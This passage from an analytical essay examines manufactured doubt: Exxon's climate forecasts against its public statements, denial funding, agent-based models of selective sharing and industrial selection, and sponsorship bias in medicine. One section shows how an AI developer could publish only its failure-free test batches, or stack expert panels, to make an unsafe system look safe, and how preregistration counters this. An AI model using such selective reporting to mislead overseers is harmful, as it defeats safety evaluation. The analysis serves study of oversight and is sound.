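where E is the typical error of the forecast and E₀ is the error of someone who predicted no change at all. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than "no change" scores 0. The company's projections averaged 67%, against 69% for the independent ones. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66%. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, was poor. It overestimated the warming, and in the test that allowed for actual gas levels it scored below zero.

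Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did. That is fair, but the accuracy of the forecasts is evidence that the science was good, not that Exxon was certain, since nobody there in 1982 could check a graph against the temperatures of 2019. Managers could know that their own scientists' estimates agreed with everyone else's, with a similar margin of error (±21%, against ±16% for the independent models), and that none of those scientists expected the warming not to happen. This rules out one possible defence, that the company had private evidence for its public doubts.

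### When the warming would show

In ten internal reports and one publication between 1979 and 1985, company scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variability. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on climate in 1995, at the early edge of that range.

In public, ExxonMobil continued to treat the human role in warming as an open question. *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget* (Supran, 2024) quotes a 2000 New York Times advertisement, headed "Unsettled Science", in which ExxonMobil wrote that it was "impossible for scientists to attribute the recent small surface temperature increase to human causes". In 2004 the company said that uncertainties still limited "objective, quantitative determinations" of the human role. It repeated the point on its website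 in 2007, and in 2013 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, still listed "what the principal drivers of climate change are" among the uncertainties.

Supran and colleagues say these claims contradicted the company's own scientists. The forecast date alone is not enough to support that, because predicting that a signal would appear around 2000 is different from observing it, and the 2000 advertisement falls within the forecast's margin of error. The company's part in the IPCC is better evidence. Supran and Oreskes (2017) point out in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* that Haroon Kheshgi, the company's principal climate scientist, contributed to the 1995 chapter that Santer led and then co-wrote the 2001 Summary for Policymakers. By 2004 ExxonMobil was disputing a conclusion that its own employee had helped to write.

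Tillerson's comments on climate models conflict more directly with Exxon's own research. In 2015 he said that "we do not really know" how the climate effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were "not that good". In 1982 Exxon's scientists had projected a difference of 1.3°C, and their projection was later given a skill score of 82%.

### Counting acknowledgement and doubt

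In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes had already compared what the company told different audiences. They read 187 documents on climate change, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements laid out like opinion articles) from the New York Times. In each document they marked the passages that acknowledged human-caused warming and those that expressed doubt about it, then labeled the whole document "acknowledge", "doubt", "both", or "no position". They counted a paper as acknowledging human-caused warming even if its authors simply assumed that emissions cause warming.

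Because doubt was reasonable in the early years, the researchers counted doubt that the world was warming only in documents from after 1990, and doubt about the human cause only in documents from after 1995. One researcher coded every document, and both separately coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall label for 89% of the sample.

The percentages below cover only documents that took a position. The last two rows come from a recount that Supran and Oreskes published in 2020, after finding more advertisements.

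| Documents | Number taking a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Expressed only doubt, not excused by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Internal documents | 20 | 80% | 5% at most |
| Other publications and speeches | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Advertorials, 1989–2004 (original count) | 26 | 12% | 81% |
| Advertorials, 1989–2004 (recount) | 39 | 21% | 72% |
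| Advertorials, 1972–2009 (recount) | 61 | 38% | 51% |

A Mobil advertorial from 1997, the year of the Kyoto negotiations, is typical of those that expressed doubt. It read, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". In another, from 2000, ExxonMobil printed a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who had collected the data, called this use of them "very misleading", because temperatures in one part of the Atlantic cannot represent those of the whole planet.

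The figure of 80% for internal documents depends heavily on excusing early doubt. Without that allowance, only 17% of the documents purely acknowledge human-caused warming, and 61% combine acknowledgement with doubt. All but two of the internal documents date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, whereas the advertorials mostly came later, so the contrast between private and public statements is largely one between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. Supran and Oreskes accept the company's claim that its researchers "mirrored global understanding". The comparison between the scientific papers and the advertorials is much stronger, because the company published both in the same years and they contradicted each other.

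### The company's reply

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University who specializes in content analysis, to review the study, and filed her review in a Texas court in March 2018. Her main complaint, quoted in Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, was that the coders were "as non-blind as could be imagined", because the investigators classified the documents themselves. Ideally, coders should not know what a study is for. Two years before publication, Oreskes had tweeted that of course Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Neuendorf also objected that the investigators had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company, though they merged only in 1999, and that the content of a text cannot show what effect it had on readers.

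Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, addressed some of this in the journal that had published the study. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he argued that the authors had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's research and relied on a small set of advertisements "cherry-picked" by Greenpeace.

In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that Swarup had not disclosed that the company paid Neuendorf, and that Neuendorf had never published her review in a peer-reviewed journal. They also pointed out that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so a relevant sample was bound to be small. For their recount, they searched newspaper archives themselves and examined 1,448 advertisements. Among those that took a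 position, the share expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%, still a large majority.

The complaint about the two companies had some merit in 2017, because the internal documents were mainly Exxon's and the advertorials before 1999 were Mobil's. To show that Mobil also knew the science, the authors cited a 1983 Mobil status report, whose writers estimated that doubling carbon dioxide could cause 1.7 to 3.3°C of warming, while noting "considerable scientific uncertainty". Bernstein, who drafted the Global Climate Coalition's primer, also worked for Mobil. After the merger, the two were a single company, which kept publishing doubt.

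The complaint about the coders has never had a full answer. Agreement between two authors who share a view doesn't reveal a bias they also share. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, used software to compare the wording of 180 documents, and again found that the company stressed some terms in public and avoided others. The software removes human judgement from one step, but it measures vocabulary, not doubt. Outsiders who did not know the study's purpose could recode the documents with fairly little effort. Still, ExxonMobil has had years to name any documents that the authors misclassified, and Swarup named none. When the company cited sentences from two advertorials in its defence, Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, replied that both advertorials were already in the sample.

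Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input in some lawsuits against oil companies and have supported divestment campaigns, and the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for part of the 2017 study. But the documents they used are mostly public, so anyone who distrusts their work can check it.

### The money

Companies also paid others to speak. The sociologist Robert Brulle has made the best-known estimates of how much money reached the organisations that oppose climate action. His first study, summarised in Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, traced $558 million in foundation grants to 91 organisations between 2003 and 2010. Their combined income was just over $900 million a year, but this also funded their work on taxes, health care, defence and other subjects, so it is not a measure of spending on climate denial.

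In *Obstructing action* (2021), Brulle, Hall and colleagues tried to estimate how much 128 organisations spent on climate work. They collected more than 615,000 documents from the organisations' websites and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, to estimate what share of each organisation's output concerned climate or energy. They then multiplied that share by the organisation's yearly spending. The total came to about $36 million a year from 2003 to 2018, with a peak of $57 million in 2012. The yearly figure is roughly 6% of the organisations' average contributions of $616 million, though the paper gives "about 8%".

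The method assumes that an organisation spends in proportion to what it puts online, and it counts any item on energy, even if the item contains nothing false about the climate. It may also miss a good deal of spending, because the sample excludes trade associations such as the American Petroleum Institute, as well as the companies' own advertising. Supran cites a separate estimate that nearly 90 US trade associations spent $3.4 billion on climate-related political activity between 2008 and 2018, most of it on advertising and public relations. The annual average is more than eight times the figure for the 128 organisations.

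Brulle and colleagues could not identify the source of 74% of contributions, and a further part came through funds that conceal their donors. According to Supran, ExxonMobil gave $39 million between 1992 and 2017, or about $1.5 million a year, to 73 organisations that denied climate science. Researchers can trace only a small part of the total to fossil-fuel companies. The core funders they can name are mainly conservative family foundations, which may have opposed climate policy because they oppose regulation in general.

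### What false disagreement does to belief

Neuendorf was right that counting advertisements cannot show whether anyone believed them, but experiments can test whether messages change beliefs, at least in the short term. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,000 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, showed them one or more messages, and asked again.

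People who saw a pie chart stating that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a page from the Oregon petition, whose organisers say that more than 31,000 American scientists reject the evidence for harmful warming, and lowered their estimate by about 9 points. (Seitz, who had accused Santer, wrote the letter that went out with the petition.) A third group saw the pie chart and then the petition, and their estimate rose by only half a point. If the two effects had simply added up, it would have risen by about 11 points, so the petition weakened the effect of a true message by more than the 9 points it lowered estimates by on its own.

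The researchers also tested a warning. Before they saw the petition, some participants read that politically motivated groups try to persuade the public that scientists disagree. These participants kept about a third of the gain from the pie chart. Those who also read a detailed rebuttal of the petition kept almost two-thirds. Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden repeated the experiment in 2020 with 392 people and could still measure the protection a week later.

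These results support the strategists of 1998, who wanted uncertainty to become conventional wisdom, in that visible disagreement does change what people think scientists believe. It is less clear that it changes anything else. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, gave a consensus message to part of a sample of 10,527 people. The message substantially corrected their estimates of scientific agreement, but it hardly changed their own beliefs about climate change and did not directly raise their support for public action. If a true message about consensus has so little effect on policy views, a false one may not have much either, at least after a single exposure. But the campaigns went on for decades, and no experiment reproduces that.

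### Seepage into science

In their 2015 paper *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that the campaigns had affected scientists as well. The paper discusses the "pause", the claim that global warming had stopped around 1998. ExxonMobil's Tillerson made a version of this claim in 2013, saying that the temperature record of the last decade "really had not changed". By then climate scientists were themselves writing about a "hiatus", and the IPCC discussed one in its 2013 report. *Seepage* argues that short periods of slower warming are normal in a noisy record and that scientists would not have named this one without outside pressure. It suggests three psychological reasons the pressure could have worked: scientists who fear being called "alarmist" may overcorrect, a loud minority may lead the majority to think it is alone, and people tend to believe that propaganda affects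 everyone except themselves.

The mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence that they operated here is weak. Scientists had an ordinary reason to study the slowdown. The surface had warmed by about 0.05°C per decade from 1998 to 2012, less than half the rate since 1951, and most models had predicted more. *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (Fyfe et al., 2016) argued that the slowdown was real and worth explaining. Santer, one of the co-authors, had unusually good reason to recognise an industry talking point. The IPCC also raised its confidence in a mainly human cause in the same report that discussed the hiatus, so any seepage did not change the main finding. It may have affected the vocabulary, since "pause" and "hiatus" both suggest that warming had stopped when it had only slowed.

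### How much delay?

Brulle and colleagues write that organised misinformation drives legislative gridlock, and Supran told the Senate much the same, but neither measured the effect. To estimate how many years the campaigns delayed legislation, a researcher would need to know what the United States would have done without them, which cannot be observed.

Other causes pushed in the same direction. Cutting emissions was expensive, and the costs fell on voters now while most of the benefits went to other people later. Cost was also one of the Senate's reasons for its vote before Kyoto. It is also hard to tell how much fossil-fuel money influences politicians. Supran cites research by Matthew Goldberg and colleagues showing that the more often members of Congress vote against environmental measures, the more money they receive from fossil-fuel companies. Companies rewarding politicians who already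 agree with them would explain this at least as well as companies changing politicians' minds.

Influence on policy is easiest to trace through cost estimates. The American Petroleum Institute repeatedly hired the same few economists to calculate what climate policy would cost, and Supran says their reports exaggerated the costs and ignored the benefits. President Trump cited these consultants' work in 2017 when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. But he had already promised to leave and could have found other figures, so the estimates may not have changed his decision.

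The campaigns probably delayed American policy to some extent, since they gave opponents a respectable reason to wait and officials cited uncertainty as their reason for waiting. Nobody has shown whether the delay was one year or fifteen. Even the polls that the coal industry planned for its trial towns in 1991 would have measured opinion in a few small places, not how their representatives voted.

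## Mathematical models: how selected evidence misleads without fraud

Researchers can simulate a scientific community with and without a propagandist, whereas they cannot observe how the 1990s would have gone without the fossil-fuel campaigns. Such a simulation can test whether people who reason well still reach false conclusions when every result they see is genuine but someone else chose which ones to show them.

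### Two treatments and a propagandist

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the strategy that American tobacco companies adopted in the 1950s. Simulated scientists choose between two actions, A and B, which could be two medical treatments. The scientists know that A works half the time. B is new, and works with a probability of either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. B is in fact better, but the scientists have to find that out. If ε is 0.05, they have to work out whether B succeeds 55% or 45% of the time.

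Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who put it above 50% try B n times, while the others use A and learn nothing new. All of them then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. With ε at 0.05, a set of results multiplies the odds that B is better by

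(0.55/0.45)^(successes − failures)

Six successes in ten trials multiply the odds that B is better by about 1.5, and four successes multiply them by about 0.67. Someone who started at 25% would move up to 33% after six successes or down to 18% after four. The simulation ends when every scientist is more than 99% sure of B or when all have given up on it. Bad luck can make a whole community give up on B, but Weatherall and colleagues set those simulations aside because they wanted to know how the public could be wrong even when scientists reached the right conclusion.

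Policymakers in the model run no trials. Each listens to k of the K scientists and starts sceptical, with a belief in B between 0 and 50%. The propagandist sees every scientist's results, talks to every policymaker, and wants them to prefer A, but may not fabricate data.

### Passing on other people's studies

In *selective sharing*, the propagandist does no research and passes on only the independent studies in which B happened to do badly. Across a wide range of settings, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

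Suppose 20 scientists each try B ten times per round. By chance, about 26% of their studies will have fewer than five successes, so the propagandist gets about five misleading studies a round. An average study has one more success than failures (5.5 against 4.5), but a misleading one has on average three more failures than successes. The five misleading studies therefore cancel out about 16 average ones, and a policymaker who listens to fewer than 16 of the 20 scientists will on average drift away from the truth.

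In this calculation, as in the main version of the model, a policymaker can count a study twice if both its author and the propagandist share it. Without double counting, listening to nine scientists is enough. Weatherall and colleagues also found the propagandist weaker in that case, though still effective.

They write the average change in a policymaker's belief b over one round as

b(new) = Yₛ × Yₚ × b(old)

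where Yₛ is the pull of the scientists and Yₚ the pull of the propagandist. Approximately,

Yₛ = [1 / (b + (1 − b)X)]^(rk), with X = [(0.5 − ε)/(0.5 + ε)]^(2nε)

Yₚ = [1 / (b + (1 − b)W)]^(rz), with W = [(0.5 − ε)/(0.5 + ε)]^(2s − n)

The share of scientists testing B is r, the number of misleading studies per round if all of them test it is z, and the average number of successes in a misleading study is s. X is always below 1, so the scientists raise belief, and W is always above 1, so the propagandist lowers it. If the product of Yₛ and Yₚ is below 1, the propagandist is winning. For a policymaker whose belief is 25%, the break-even point from these approximate formulas is 18 scientists out of 20, slightly higher than the direct calculation gives.

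Larger studies are less likely to point the wrong way. With ten trials each, 26% of studies do, compared with about 13% with 100 trials and fewer than 0.1% with 1,000. A large study that does come out wrong is more convincing than a small one, but in most settings such studies are so rare that the propagandist still fails to mislead.

Weatherall and colleagues also found that adding more scientists does not help policymakers who can listen to only a fixed number of them, because the extra scientists also produce extra misleading studies for the propagandist to share. Earlier work on these networks had found that scientists who communicate less take longer to agree but are less likely to settle on the wrong answer. Weatherall and colleagues found that this delay can do harm when the propagandist is winning, because it gives the propagandist more time to influence the public.

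### Running many small studies and publishing a few

In *biased production*, the propagandist pays for trials of B, conducts them honestly, and publishes only the studies that favour A. This is selective reporting, and its effect depends heavily on how the propagandist divides the trials into studies. The table shows how 50 trials of B can affect a policymaker who starts at 25% and has heard nothing else, again with a true success rate of 55%.

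| Division of the 50 trials | Chance that a study favours A | Average number to publish | Belief in B afterwards (average effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 studies of 1 trial | 45% | 22.5 | 0.4% |
| 5 studies of 10 trials | 26% | 1.3 | 13% |
| 1 study of 50 trials | 20% | 0.2 | 22% |

A propagandist who runs single-trial studies can publish every failure and no successes, while one who runs a 50-trial study has nothing to publish four times out of five. Real journals would not print a study of one patient as a clinical trial, so Weatherall and colleagues advise the propagandist to use the smallest studies that people will accept.

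A propagandist who produces its own studies needs money, and does better the more trials it funds. In this case, more independent scientists always help policymakers, because the misleading results come from the propagandist's own studies. A propagandist who instead shares only the independent studies that favor its position spends almost nothing, and nobody can dismiss those studies as industry-funded. This selective sharing works best when the question is hard, the field is large, the studies are small, and policymakers know few scientists. Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists pool their small studies before publishing.

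They also simulated a journalist who had no wish to mislead and reported one study from each side in every round. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than those who saw two randomly chosen studies.

### How well the model fits the climate case

The simulated policymakers take every study at face value. They could discount the evidence if they knew someone had filtered it, so the propagandist depends on their ignorance. This is why it matters that the Global Climate Coalition used other organisations' names at the 1996 Geneva conference.

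The model also suits drug trials better than climate science, which has only one temperature record. The closest thing to a small study is a short stretch of that record. In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) gave simulated scientists the real temperatures from 1950 to 2017, one year at a time. The scientists started 99% sure that the climate was not changing. Each year they calculated the trend β over recent years (15 in most runs) and multiplied the odds of climate change by 10^(β − S), where S is a bias against seeing warming, set to zero for ordinary scientists.

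Agents who looked at only three years at a time still became convinced, because the short trends were upward on average. To keep an agent in denial, the researchers had to set S above zero, so that the agent would discount whatever trend it saw. Selecting short periods could delay a fair-minded person from becoming convinced, but could not prevent it. This limits the tobacco model's reach, but only for agents who look at the data themselves. The simulated public, like most voters, never looked at the data and relied on what scientists and contrarians told them.

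Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, objects that the two-treatment models represent science as a single question that scientists answer by endless repetition. Schöppl's alternative has 30 agents and nine pieces of evidence, connected by known causes. When a quarter of the agents shared only the misleading pieces, the community's average error roughly doubled for much of the simulation. But the error faded as other agents found the remaining evidence, because the industry had a finite stock of true but misleading facts. In the two-treatment models, the supply of misleading evidence never runs out, which probably exaggerates the danger for questions that a few decisive observations can settle.

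None of these researchers estimated their models' settings from data on a real campaign. Weatherall and colleagues argue that their model, combined with the historical record, gives strong reason to think that the tobacco strategy caused delay. The model is a good answer to the objection that such a strategy could not fool rational people, but it provides much less evidence about how long the delay was.

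### Industrial selection and the heart drugs

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a way to shift a field's findings without withholding any study. Scientists use different methods, and some methods tend to give results that a company likes. The company funds the scientists who already use those methods.

Their example is a class of drugs against irregular heartbeat (arrhythmia). Doctors prescribed them widely because they believed a steadier heartbeat would prevent fatal heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make the arrhythmia worse and that most patients needed no treatment. Lown's group judged a drug by whether patients lived, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether it made irregular beats rarer, a test that took days or weeks instead of years and cost far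 less.

Drug companies chose to fund Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept using the method that favoured the drugs published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels. By the mid-1980s, researchers without industry money were using the method too.

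In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs greatly increased mortality. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of people. They stress that Morganroth held the same views before and after taking industry money, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his mind.

To check that this could happen without any unconscious corruption, they simulated 20 researchers who compare no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher's method adds a personal error to these rates. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, three percentage points in the main runs. The money pays for extra trials. From time to time a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher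 i with probability

Eᵢ / (E₁ + E₂ + …)

where E is the number of trials that each remaining researcher runs per round. Someone who runs 75 trials and gets funding for 100 more is therefore over twice as likely to pass on a method as an unfunded colleague who runs 75.

The more money the company gave, the fewer researchers ended up choosing the better option. When all the researchers used the same method, the funding had no effect because the company had no differences to select from. But wide differences in method misled the community even without a company, so industrial selection worsens an existing weakness.

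Holman and Bruner point out that the usual remedies, such as protecting whistle-blowers, the freedom to publish and outside oversight, would not have helped, because nobody had done anything to report. Even independent funding can make matters worse. It did so when a simulated public agency gave grants to the most productive researchers, because some of them owed their productivity to industry money. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

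Unlike real researchers, however, the simulated ones never examine each other's methods. Many of the industry-funded cardiologists helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers. Science corrected itself in this case, but only after doctors had prescribed the drugs for years.

### True but distracting research

Companies can also pay for good research on a different question. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, discuss Coca-Cola's support for studies of exercise and weight. In their example, a person gives a 60% chance that sugary drinks are causing obesity and a 40% chance that inactivity is. Learning that obesity has risen raises these probabilities to 77% and 52%. If good research then establishes that inactivity is a cause, the probability for sugary drinks falls to 63%, because inactivity already explains some of the rise.

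Given these assumptions, 63% is the right answer. The example therefore proves that accurate research can lower belief in an industrial cause, but not that the lower belief is wrong. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that companies give the public a large amount of research on one cause and leave out research on the other, which does distort the evidence people see.

A company can promote a remedy that does not work, as the tobacco industry did with filters, so that people connect the product less strongly with the harm. Or it can draw attention to the side effects of a policy. Suppose a reader values the climate benefit of wind power at +1 and thinks it 80% likely, and values the harm to birds at −1 and thinks it 50% likely. The policy is then worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to that reader. If true reports about birds raise the perceived likelihood of harm to 90%, the policy's value falls to −0.1, although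 the reader's belief about the climate benefit has not changed. The American Petroleum Institute's repeated cost studies worked in a similar way.

### Reassurance for sale

Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, come closest to a model of reassurance. Their company buys pieces of evidence that its product is harmless, and citizens mistake these for independent science. If scientists think the product harmful with probability p, and the company supplies m pieces of evidence, citizens believe it harmful with probability

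q = p / (p + (1 − p)φᵐ)

where φ is the chance that an experiment gives the right answer divided by the chance that it gives the wrong one. If scientists are 80% sure of harm and experiments are right 80% of the time, φ is 4. One piece of evidence brings citizens down to 50%, and two bring them down to 20%.

In Bramoullé and Orset's model, a company spends more on reassuring evidence as scientists become surer of the harm. It stops abruptly once that evidence would cost more than lenient regulation is worth to the company. Bramoullé and Orset think this explains sudden reversals in industry positions. The climate record fits the model only loosely, since companies left the Global Climate Coalition one at a time over several years.

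### Twenty batches of tests

An AI developer could mislead people without inventing evidence or even paying an outsider for it. Suppose its system fails in 2% of runs, and the developer tests it in batches of 50. A batch has no failures with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the developer runs 20 batches, about seven will have no failures (7.3 on average, containing 364 runs), and it can publish only those.

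A careful reader might now apply the "rule of three", which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. If n runs produced no failures, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. For 364 clean runs the limit is about 0.8%, so the true rate is nearly two and a half times the highest rate the reader would consider plausible.

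Every published run took place, and the reader calculated correctly. But the rule only holds if nobody chose the runs for their results. Here a batch was published only if it had no failures, so the lack of failures is weak evidence about the system. It does rule out very high failure rates, because a system that failed in a fifth of its runs would almost never produce a clean batch of 50.

As with the propagandist's trials, small batches are the most useful for misleading people. Each row below divides the same 1,000 runs differently.

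| Runs per batch | Batches | Clean batches, on average | Clean runs to publish, on average | Upper limit by the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 82 | 817 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 20 | 7.3 | 364 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 133 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.1 | Usually none | None |

Running more tests makes the deception worse. If the developer ran about 165 batches of 50 tests and published only the batches without failures, it could report about 3,000 clean runs. It could use them to support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate of a system that fails one time in 50.

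### Registering the batches in advance

Now suppose the developer must enter each batch in a public register before running it. If it then publishes every batch, readers see about 20 failures in 1,000 runs. They estimate a failure rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%, however the developer divided the runs.

Registration works even if the developer withholds the bad batches, because readers only need a complete list of the batches. They see 20 registered batches but only seven results, all clean. If they assume that each missing batch contained at least one failure, they can infer at least 13 failures in 1,000 runs. They can also estimate the failure rate by solving (1 − p)^50 = 7/20, which gives 2.1%.

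The register is hard to keep complete because a developer could try out a batch in private and register it only if it looked promising. To catch this, someone would have to compare the register with the company's computing logs. The developer could also vary the instructions given to the system until a batch showed no problems, so *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting among the threats to such trials and gives the example of a team that runs three and publishes only the one with a positive result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives developers full credit only if they state whether they registered in advance which results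 would have changed their conclusion.

A register does not prevent industrial selection. If a developer funds evaluators whose tests seldom find problems, the system will look safer than it is, even if the evaluators register every test and publish every result.

### Blocking a consensus and creating one

A developer that faced a ban like the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would need both a clean test record and agreement among experts, and such agreement is harder to arrange than disagreement.

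Lewandowsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single dissenting opinion made people less confident that the evidence could guide policy. In their simulation, contrarians who made up 3% of the scientific community could keep the public from accepting climate change if they sent about half of the messages that the public received. The simulated public took much longer to accept it than real Americans did, so the exact shares mean little. A company may not need a rival finding to create doubt. In the signalling model in *Merchants of Doubt* (2016), a policymaker relies on an expert group for advice and faces a fixed cost for acting. According to the Paris School of Economics' summary, a firm can profit by making the group's bias harder to judge, even if the policymaker's average estimate of that bias stays the same.

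Even when contrarians made up 20% of the simulated scientific community and sent half of its messages, they delayed the scientists' agreement but never reversed it. In other research, a committed minority of 10 to 25% overturned a majority view. Lewandowsky and colleagues think the simulated scientists held out because they could keep checking the temperature record. Experts on an AI system that does not exist yet would have no such record, and might be easier to sway.

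A developer could avoid having to persuade experts by influencing who counts as one. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers think a system is safe, 40 do not, and the law requires 90% to agree that it is. The developer could try to change the minds of 30 opponents, or it could try to get 34 of them disqualified, which would leave 60 of 66 in favour. If the law relies on a panel of 20, the developer needs 18 favourable members. A random draw would produce such a panel less than once in 200 times, but someone who picks the members could produce one every time. Industrial selection would have a similar effect more slowly, by changing who becomes prominent enough to be invited.

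Someone who only wants to keep a controversy going has much less need to control the list. If 97 out of 100 experts agree, the other three can fill the opposing seat at every hearing. Choosing the experts therefore matters more for manufactured reassurance than for manufactured doubt. This conclusion rests on simple counting and on models of doubt, since none of these researchers simulated a consensus on safety. It also depends on how strict the rule is. If the rule required only a bare majority, the developer in the example would already have won. A strict rule also makes obstruction easy, because three seats on the panel of 20 could keep the ban in place.

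## Statistical studies: company ties and research findings in medicine, tobacco and technology

In the models, company money shifts what a field believes even when every researcher is honest. Medicine is a good place to check whether this happens in practice, because most clinical trial reports name their funders and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes how researchers usually do this. They collect the trials in an area, group them by funder, and count how often each group favours the product. They usually find a *sponsorship effect*, meaning that industry-funded studies reach conclusions that suit the funder more often than other studies do.

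### Drugs and medical devices

In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled 75 such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a non-profit network that reviews medical evidence. They expressed each result as a risk ratio, which is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

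| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

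If 60 of every 100 independent trials favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials do. The evidence on harms is much poorer, with only four papers and an interval so wide that sponsored studies could be reporting far fewer harms than others or somewhat more. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as very low for harms, moderate for efficacy and low for overall conclusions. Even in medicine, then, it is well established that sponsorship affects findings about whether a product works, but not that it affects findings about safety.

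Sponsored trials did better than other trials at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment) and about as well at randomising patients and following them up. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the biases measured by standard checklists cannot explain the difference in results. Those checklists assess how well researchers carried out a trial, but a company can influence the result earlier, by choosing the question. For example, a well-blinded trial of the heart drugs would have passed most of the checklists even if it counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths.

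Siena and colleagues examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). Siena and colleagues report this difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, since the odds of a favourable result were about 11.6 to 1 with industry funding alone and 4 to 1 with mixed funding. The risk ratio is only 1.15, because an odds ratio makes a difference look much larger than a risk ratio does when the outcome is common. Bias may not explain all of the high success rate, since companies drop most weak drugs before they reach a large trial.

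There are exceptions to the pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of 49 animal studies of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), found that studies without industry money reported larger benefits. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. That difference could be due to chance, as the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.60. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know how well its drug works, which may be why industry-sponsored studies reported smaller benefits even though their conclusions favoured the drug.

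### Passive smoking

The tobacco industry's influence on reviews was far stronger. Reviews assess what the existing research shows, much as an expert panel does. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero covered 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had tobacco-industry affiliations, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

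The published odds ratio is about 88, but going by the percentages, affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm, not 88 times. Few of the reviews were systematic, so authors had a good deal of freedom to choose which studies to discuss.

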